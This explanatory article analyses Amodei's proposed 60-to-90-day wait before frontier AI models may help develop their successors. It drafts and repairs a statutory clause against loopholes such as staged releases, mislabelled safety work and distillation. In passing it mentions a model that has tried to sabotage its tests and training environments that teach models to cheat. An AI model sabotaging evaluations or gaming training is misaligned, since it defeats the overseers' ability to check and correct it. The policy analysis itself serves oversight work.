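- Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
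- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, in an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.
- A speed limit on self-improvement. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to develop its successors.
- Pacing by capability. An agency would set capability thresholds and could stop the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety, which Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power.

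The fourth principle is the closest to a finished rule, because Amodei gives a number for it but not for the fifth. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei describes a spectrum that starts with everyday tasks, such as writing code to filter training data, which AI models have done for years. At the far end, each model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen.

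He would therefore require a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before anyone uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the loop from speeding up out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

### How far behind the helper models would be

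The waiting period in Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. Mynavi News reports that models the company has cleared for internal use can still do safety and security research during it. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The trial doesn't bind other developers, such as Google. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and it has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

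The AI Futures Project version is much stricter, since it would bar models from helping with AI research until nine months after they finish training.

One way to compare the three is by how much weaker the permitted helper would be than the newest model. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that METR found the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic uses the same figure in *When AI builds itself*. If the doubling continues smoothly, after a wait of w months the newest model can complete tasks 2 to the power of w/4 times as long as those the helper can. The table assumes that the newest model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours.

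| Version | Wait | Newest model ahead by a factor of | Longest task for the helper | Most turns of the loop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 1.08 | 14.8 hours | 26 |
| Amodei's proposal, lower end | 60 days | 1.4 | 11.4 hours | 6 |
| Amodei's proposal, upper end | 90 days | 1.7 | 9.6 hours | 4 |
| AI Futures Project | 9 months | 4.8 | 3.4 hours | 1.3 |

The last column shows how often a new model could help build the next one if training took no time. This frequency may matter more than the factor. Without a waiting period, a company with very fast AI researchers could repeat this cycle many times before anyone outside noticed. A 90-day wait limits it to four cycles a year, however clever the models become.

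The factors depend heavily on the doubling time. Outlook Business also reports that Claude went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to twelve-hour tasks by April 2026. At that rate, task length doubles every 3.3 months, which would raise the 90-day factor to about 1.8 and the nine-month factor to about 6.5. Capability also rises in jumps as new models are released, so the real gap on a given day could be much larger or smaller.

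Using a weaker AI helper slows research by less than these factors might suggest, because research also depends on people and computing power. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, he finds the 14-day wait more useful for slowing capabilities than the six-week pretraining delay, which delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days in his model.

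### A first draft

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that it is very easy to say you want to pace the frontier but much harder to defend a particular mechanism. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay on the speed limit doesn't include bill text or identify a sponsor or committee.

The following clause is therefore an illustration and does not come from the essay or any bill. The 3 points and the three years are invented.

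> (1) This section applies when a developer trains a model that scores at least 3 points higher than its previous frontier model on the designated capability index.
>
> (2) The waiting period starts when training ends and lasts 90 days.
>
> (3) During the waiting period, the developer may not use the model for research that would make future frontier models more capable.
>
> (4) Safety and security research is exempt.
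>
> (5) The agency may extend the waiting period if the model poses an unacceptable risk.
>
> (6) This section expires three years after it takes effect.

The rule has an expiry date because the effect of a 90-day wait may soon change. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every two months, the same wait would leave the helper behind by a factor of 2.8.

### One advance in several steps

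Suppose a developer improves its model by 8 points in four steps of 2 points, each of which counts as a new model. No step reaches 3 points, so the developer never has to wait.

The law can prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed a wait. The first step would then be free, but the second would be 4 points above the old model and would have to wait. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define one version of the delay in much the same way: a company may use AI for research only if it is no more capable than the AI it had some months earlier. (The first author is Lifland, under his forum name.)

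The margin also has to shrink. Epoch AI measured progress of about 20 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, 3 points equals about 55 days of progress, so a company that could always use models up to 3 points above the last one to complete a wait would in effect be only 35 days behind instead of 90. A 1-point margin equals about 18 days, which leaves most of the wait in place.

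Comparing a company's new model only with its own earlier ones is also unfair to newcomers. A company that is catching up makes large advances, so it would have to wait repeatedly over models weaker than those the leader already uses. Each new model should therefore be compared with the best model from any covered company that has completed a wait.

This repair reduces the rule's coverage somewhat. If a follower finishes an equally capable model 60 days after the leader, both can start using their models on the same day, even though the follower's has been studied for only 30 days. The repair also makes the rule less transparent, because someone has to test internal versions that the public never hears about.

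### Capability work with a safety label

Safety research is exempt because it would be perverse to keep the best model from people trying to make AI safer. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work in its trial. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but does not mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or recording which jobs used the new model.

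Some projects belong in both categories. Suppose a team uses the new model to find training environments that teach models to cheat. Removing those environments makes the next model safer and probably more capable. Under the first draft, the company could reasonably call this safety work, and a strict inspector could reasonably call it forbidden research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check how companies use their chips, which would also help here. The company would log each job's owner, computing time, code, data and, where relevant, the model involved. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs, counting any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that were not counted as capability work, with larger projects more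 likely to be picked, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If a tenth of the computing power labelled as safety research really goes to capability work, the chance that 30 draws include at least one such project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the share is only 2%, the chance falls to 45%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on reading about it. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough against a determined company, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

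Their broad definition would make the team with the faulty environments wait 90 days, which seems too strict. The clause could instead use the AI Futures Project's publication requirement. A registered project would be exempt automatically if the company publishes the results, and otherwise only if an embedded evaluator approves it. Requiring the evaluator's approval adds some discretion, but only for work the company wants to keep secret.

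### An early start to the clock

A developer could announce on 1 March that training has ended, continue with what it calls fine-tuning until 30 April, and start using the much stronger model on 30 May. It would formally have waited 90 days, but people would have had only 30 days to study the final model.

The first draft has a worse gap. It forbids nothing until training ends, so staff could use an unfinished version for research throughout the months of reinforcement learning. The clause also covers only the model itself, so they could train a small model on the new model's answers and use the small model instead.

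To close these gaps, the ban should apply from the start of training and cover unfinished versions and models trained on the new model's answers. It needs an exception for the model's own training, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from those attempts. The 90 days should start when an embedded evaluator receives the finished weights. If further training raises the score more than 1 point above that of the version the evaluator received, a new wait should begin. Measuring from the previous version instead would let the developer again divide a large improvement into small ones.

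The drawback is that the rule can require a new wait even when the model has become less dangerous. Suppose the developer retrains the model to remove a dangerous behavior, and the retraining also raises its score by 2 points. The model is safer than before, but the developer has to wait again and may therefore be tempted to put off the fix.

### When two measures disagree

One index may put a new model 4 points ahead and another only half a point, so the law has to name which one to use. But a single index could miss the kind of model the clause exists to deal with, such as one that improves little on a general index but a great deal at designing experiments.

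The clause should therefore use two tests, a general index and a set of AI research tasks, and require a wait if either shows an improvement of more than 1 point. Because a general index can be off by 2 or 3 points, many models that are hardly better than their predecessors will have to wait, which ties the requirement less closely to real danger. But a false alarm does fairly little harm, since the developer can still sell the model and use it for other work, and its researchers can keep using the previous one.

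Since so many models would wait anyway, a drafter could drop the measurements and use the AI Futures Project's age rule for everything. An age rule needs only a date, so it is easier to verify and leaves officials nothing to interpret. But it would make followers and makers of modest models wait for no good reason, and it does not adjust when a rival abroad catches up.

### An extension for one company

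Amodei would let the agency increase the wait "substantially". Suppose it extends company A's wait from 90 to 180 days and leaves company B's at 90. If both finish equally capable models on the same day, B can start using its model for research three months before A. The agency could cite "unacceptable risk" whether it had found a real danger in A's model or an official disliked A.

Extensions should therefore apply to every model above a published score. If only one model poses the danger, officials can use their separate power to block it, which requires written reasons, a right of appeal and an expiry date. This again removes officials' discretion over extensions, but it also makes extensions depend less on how each model behaves, because a company with a well-behaved model has to wait as long as one whose model has tried to sabotage its tests.

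An official could still choose a score that only company A has reached. But capping each extension at 90 days, and requiring a second body to agree to any further extension, would limit the harm.

### A foreign rival draws level

If a Chinese company matches the best American models, American developers will argue that the wait is helping China. But an escape clause that lets officials suspend the wait whenever the American lead is "insufficient" would probably apply all the time. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

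The law could let companies use a model without waiting if it scores no higher than the best one released by a developer outside the law's reach. The law would then never require American researchers to use a weaker model than the best one publicly available from abroad, and officials would not have to decide how large a lead is enough.

With a lead of 6 to 7 months, this exception would not affect a 90-day wait. It would cut a nine-month wait to 6 or 7 months, which at the four-month doubling time reduces the factor from 4.8 to about 3. But the lead may be smaller in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. China appears to be closest there, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and this skill matters most because most AI research is software work. The foreign model should therefore have to match the American one on both tests.

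The exception should also lift the wait only up to the foreign model's level, instead of ending it altogether. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. (The Institute for Progress's higher figure of 16 compares the top developers.) A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so equal test scores would not mean that China had caught up. Parrack also considers the objection that the United States might lose its lead by accident, and an exception that takes effect automatically gives some protection against that.

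An American company that wants to skip the wait has a reason to promote inflated scores for foreign models, so the agency should test those models itself. The exception also means that the waiting period covers fewer models. Once an equally capable model exists abroad, companies may use a model that nobody has had time to study, even if its faults are worse than the foreign model's.

### The repaired clause

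> (1) A covered developer's new model must wait if, on either of two designated tests, it scores more than 1 point above the best model that has completed a wait. Models released before this section takes effect count as having waited.
>
> (2) The wait ends 90 days after an embedded evaluator receives the finished weights. A new wait begins if further training raises either score more than 1 point above that version's.
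>
> (3) From the start of training until the wait ends, no covered developer may use the model to write code, design experiments, or produce or grade training data for frontier models. This ban also covers unfinished versions of the model and models trained on its answers. The model may still be used in its own training.
>
> (4) Safety and security research is exempt if the developer registers the project beforehand and either publishes the results or has the evaluator's approval. The developer must log every job that uses the model before the wait ends.
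>
> (5) The agency may extend the wait by up to 90 days for all models above a published score. It must publish its reasons, and any further extension needs the appeal body's agreement.
>
> (6) A model need not wait if a single model released by a developer outside this law's reach scores at least as high on both tests.
>
> (7) The evaluator must publish the dates of each wait and, every three months, a summary of the exempt projects.
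>
> (8) This section expires three years after it takes effect.

This draft is more than twice as long as the first, and it depends on evaluators with real access to the logs. Without them, a company could appear to comply with paragraphs 2 to 4 without actually doing so. A legislature that cannot provide such evaluators would do better with a plain age rule.

### Critics on both sides

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is largely right, and the repaired clause would not stop the acceleration either. A waiting period limits how often new models can help build their successors, but not how large each improvement is. If each generation of helpers is much better than the last, research keeps accelerating despite the 90-day delay.

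Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. elifland and romeo judge a cap on computing power for capability research as good as a delay or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately while the delay has more of its effect later. Dean and Larsen's example of such a cap cuts the share of computing power for capability research from 66% to 20%. That is a far heavier burden than a 90-day wait, so a drafter who shares Yoon's worry should probably start with the wait.

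Other critics think the proposal gives too much power to the wrong people. Le Pogam called the regulator a single point of failure and considers the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. The repaired clause answers part of his objection by barring the agency from shortening the wait or singling out a company by name. But the agency still chooses the tests, and a bad choice could hurt one company more than another.

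The AI researcher Jeremy Howard worries more about the leading company. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, he suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but he thinks companies that say they do should accept this rule.

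The first half of his argument fails because the second-ranked company could use the leader's model to build a better one, so the frontier would still advance. His concern about power is harder to dismiss. During a wait, the leader may keep its new model private and use it for anything other than frontier research, including finding flaws in other companies' software. A drafter could reduce this advantage by letting outside safety researchers use the model during the wait, provided it is secure enough.

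Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. The only federal bill Anthropic has backed is its own draft from October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's leaders apparently call the draft a mistake, but Bullock finds that implausible. He proposes to write the strong federal bill the essay describes and let Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.
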